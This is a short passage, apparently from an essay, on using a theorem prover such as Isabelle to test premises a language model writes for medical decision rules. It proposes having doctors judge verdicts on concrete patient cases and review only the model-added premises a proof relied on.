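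Proofs that are easy to produce can also help people find bad premises. A hospital could have a prover apply GPT-4o's rule about non-autonomous refusals to a patient with a living will, a patient whose daughter has legal authority to decide, and a patient whose fever will pass by the evening. A doctor could then judge the verdicts, which is easier than judging the rule in the abstract. The language model could generate further cases, although it may miss the same ones it missed when it wrote the rule.

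The doctor's time then becomes the limit, because a model can add premises faster than anyone can review them. Isabelle reports which premises a proof used, so the system could show the doctor only those that the model had added and the proof depended on. The doctor would then have one sentence to review for the feverish patient.
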